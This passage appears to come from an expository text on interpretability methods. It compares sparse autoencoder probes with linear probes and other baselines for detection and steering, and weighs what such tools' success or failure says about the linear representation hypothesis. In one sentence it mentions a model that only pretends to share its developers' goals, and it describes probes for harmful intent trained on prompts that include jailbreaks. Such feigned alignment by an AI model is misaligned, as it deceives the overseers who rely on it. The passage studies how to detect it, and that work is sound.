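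Researchers who add a direction need to compare it with random ones as carefully as those who remove one. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the output fastest, so almost any direction with some connection to the output will change it more. A harder comparison uses random directions along which the activations vary as much as along the proposed one, and adds the same amount of each. If a researcher reports the best of 100 candidates, the fair comparison is with the best of 100 random directions. Ineffective interventions also have to score poorly on the measure used, which was not true of the editing score on which Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries did fairly well.

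For an untrained network, the researcher should fit a new map with the same training budget, because a map fitted to the trained network would almost certainly fail on another one and make the comparison look better than it is. An untrained network also doesn't help much in determining which algorithm a trained network follows. That requires networks that solve the task in a known but different way, like those that Sutter and colleagues trained on P, Q and R. The nonlinear maps failed to separate the two algorithms in that experiment, but the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs. It is not known whether a stricter split, like the one with new names, would separate them.

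## Is it reasonable to build a hypothesis into a tool before it is confirmed?

Researchers can't avoid building assumptions into their tools, since even an intervention needs some rule for choosing which part of an activation to change. Building in an unconfirmed hypothesis is reasonable if they test the tool's findings by other means, or if they only need the tool to do a job. But the tool's success or failure at that job is usually weak evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

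### A source of hypotheses

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence. One modest conclusion is that they have something to test. A hypothesis can come from a tool with false assumptions, as long as the test doesn't rely on the same assumptions.

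*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from a standard dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One sparse autoencoder latent seemed to detect ungrammatical text, but it was also active on sentences labelled grammatical. Many of these turned out to contain errors, which suggested that some labels were wrong. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. This result doesn't depend on whether the latent is one of the network's own features.

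A second latent helped separate text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The researchers counted the final tokens and found that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

An ordinary linear probe also led to both discoveries, so neither required the assumption of sparsity. An autoencoder can offer several leads where a probe offers one direction, but the descriptions of its latents can mislead. One latent that identified places in Italy almost perfectly was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

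A hypothesis about the network itself is harder to check independently, because the obvious next step is to steer along the latent's direction, which again assumes that the network represents the concept as a direction. Behavioural tests can avoid that assumption. If a latent suggests that a model recognises harmful requests by their violent vocabulary, a researcher can write harmful requests without such words and see whether the model still refuses.

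### A decomposition judged by its uses

Other researchers value a decomposition for what it lets them do, whether or not its parts are ones the network itself uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend this view because autoencoders trained from different random seeds find different latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) treat an autoencoder simply as a set of linear probes with unknown labels.

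In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that it was unclear whether a model has a set of "true concepts" to find. An imperfect tool could still help detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The researchers reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will eventually be useful for such ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore wanted to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability.

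On this view, researchers can use a probe or a sparse autoencoder before anyone has confirmed the linear representation hypothesis or the superposition hypothesis, but they have to show that the tool is useful.

### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. To build an autoencoder probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They expected this to help when data were scarce or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit noise.

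For most comparisons, the researchers imagined a practitioner with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data. The researchers then repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the choices. If the probes are useful, adding them should raise the test AUC, which is the probability that the chosen method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

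With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The probes did not improve results on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. They also did not beat logistic regression when the researchers randomly changed up to half of the training labels.

Probes built on sparse autoencoder latents often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in their French translations, where it wasn't active on the phrase at all.

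Some of the apparent advantages of autoencoder probes came from comparing them with weak baselines. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when they could use latents from every token, but fell to 8.7% once ordinary probes could also use every token. In an earlier project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that autoencoder probes beat ordinary methods 27% of the time across datasets and amounts of training data. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

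Smith and colleagues tested one task in more depth, detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some had jailbreaks attached, and others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used prompts from other sources, as well as jailbreaks and innocent requests the probes hadn't seen.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the final test, with an AUC above 0.999. No single latent could fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the final test, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

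They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of on the original activations. This reduced the AUC by only 0.002 on similar prompts but by 0.048 on the final test, so the reconstruction lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoder. An early version of the training data had questions only among the harmless prompts, and the researchers noticed this because an autoencoder latent for question marks separated the classes so well. They corrected the data before training either kind of probe, so the linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder. Even so, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this study and other negative results.

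### Autoencoders for steering

The evidence on steering is more mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) found that steering with top-*k* latents worked almost as well as steering with directions learned from labels, but on one narrow task, in which the model works out which of two named people receives an object.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *AxBench*. They took 500 latent descriptions for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and treated each description as a concept. They measured how well various methods detected each concept in text and steered the model to write about it. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. A low rating on any of these makes the overall score low.

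| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

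Choosing latents by labelled examples instead of by description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same autoencoder. The descriptions therefore caused much of the poor detection, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, which doesn't use the network's activations.

Better detection didn't bring better steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. So a method can be useful for detecting a concept without being useful for controlling it.

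Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underrated autoencoders. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that were active on a large share of tokens in posts with that tag but seldom in other posts. After filtering for latents likely to affect the model's output, they kept at most the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting.

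Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but their comparison with LoRA isn't like for like. They selected topics for which the autoencoder had a promising latent, while the LoRA score came from the original concepts. Prompting also improved on the new topics, which suggests that they were easier. The study gives good reason to think that some latents control the topics they detect, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder will have a suitable latent for a concept chosen in advance.

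### What success and failure imply

A tool can work even if its assumptions are false. Sailors can treat the stars as points on a sphere centred on the earth and still find their position correctly. Similarly, steering along a latent can work because the direction is close enough to something that affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen found that autoencoders with many active latents steered about as well as very sparse ones. Successful steering is therefore little evidence for the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

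A tool's success is stronger evidence for a hypothesis when the tool works *because* of that assumption. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) comes closer to showing such a link. The task was to match mathematical statements written in different formal languages. The best method compared the statements' latents and gave rare latents more weight. In the usual formula, a latent active in *n* of *N* texts gets the weight ln(N/n), so a latent active in 10 of 1,000 texts gets a weight of 4.6 and one active in 500 gets 0.7.

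Without these weights, the latents did worse than the original activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. With the weights but a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, the method did worse than the original activations on every task. Applying the weights to the entries of the original activations also worked less well on most tasks. The method's success therefore depended on learned latents that respond selectively. This is better evidence than a high score alone, although latents that each marked a cluster of similar statements might also have worked.

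A tool can also fail even when its assumptions are true. Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. Or it may be, but the autoencoder learned those concepts badly or missed some. The autoencoder's dictionary may also represent misleading cues just as well as reliable ones. The first explanation would be a problem for the whole approach, but the second could result from poor training.

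The linear probe succeeded where the autoencoder failed, though both assume linearity. The failure is therefore evidence about the autoencoder's other assumptions or its training, and it doesn't count against the claim that harmful intent has a direction.

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, so even an autoencoder that found them perfectly might not have beaten ordinary probes. Suppose an autoencoder has a 0.3 probability of winning if the sparse linear hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, a win raises that to 0.75, while a loss lowers it only to 0.44. Three independent losses would lower it to 0.32.

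The actual losses aren't independent, because Kantamneni, Smith, Wu and their colleagues all relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose report that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same random seed. A flaw in the collection could have affected all three studies. The losses matter much more for deciding whether to use these autoencoders today than for judging the hypothesis, because that decision is the same whether the hypothesis or the training is to blame.

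### Finding only what one looks for

The harm from an unconfirmed constraint can build up over many studies. Suppose two networks each have 100 properties that researchers want to find. The first represents 80 of them linearly and the second only 20. A linear probe succeeds on 90% of the linear properties and on 30% of the rest, because it can often read other formats well enough.

| | Mostly linear network | Mostly nonlinear network |
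|---|---|---|
| Successes on linear properties | 72 | 18 |
| Successes on other properties | 6 | 24 |
| Failures | 22 | 58 |

If researchers publish only their successes, the literature will describe both networks as collections of directions, 78 in one and 42 in the other. Readers won't be able to tell from the published list that most of the second network's "directions" belong to properties with another format. The difference shows up in the failures, so researchers have a strong reason to publish them and to report how many properties they tried.

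Few failures of sparse autoencoders had been published by early 2025, when Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two other papers that had found autoencoders unhelpful on practical tasks. An autoencoder also has fewer visible failures than a probe, because it always returns a dictionary. Researchers noticed the circle of weekdays only because they examined groups of latents instead of interpreting each one separately.

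Removing the constraints isn't a remedy, since unrestricted alignment maps can fit almost anything, including random networks.

### Rival constraints and research programmes

Defenders of built-in hypotheses can reply that other researchers can build in different ones. Some have done so, with autoencoders designed to find nearby points and probes that use curved distances. Comparing such tools on the same activations can reveal structure that a single tool would not show. The methods in Kantamneni and colleagues' study could be used for this kind of comparison, because three of the five ordinary ones (nearest neighbours, decision trees and neural networks) don't assume that a property has a direction. If those three regularly beat the linear methods on new data, that would count against linear accessibility.

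Researchers have to put similar effort into each tool they compare, though. Linear probes and standard autoencoders have had years of refinement, so a new tool may perform worse because nobody has yet learned to train it well.

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued for a more lenient standard, under which scientists may protect the central assumptions of a research programme from refutation as long as the programme keeps predicting new facts and some of those predictions succeed. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846, they found Neptune close to the predicted place. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it.

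By this standard, linear representation has a better record than sparse dictionaries. Neel Nanda expected that Othello-GPT would represent the board linearly, and this led to the discovery of the "mine" and "yours" directions. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent also fits the hypothesis, though Smith and colleagues hadn't predicted it and were surprised.

The prediction that a few sparse dictionary latents would generalise better than a dense probe failed in both probing studies. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs were better at reconstruction, but their probing scores rose only slightly, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. A research programme is in a weaker position if it improves mainly on its own measure of success and the improvements don't carry over to other tasks.

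The record could still change. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their labelling method on one layer and seven forums, then got broadly similar results on another layer and four more forums, which is at least a modest predictive success for their repair. The matching study found a task where selective latents have a clear advantage. But Smith and colleagues admit that it isn't yet clear which tasks suit autoencoders best. Until defenders of autoencoders can predict which tasks those are, they will be able to explain a success on one task and a failure on another equally easily after the fact.
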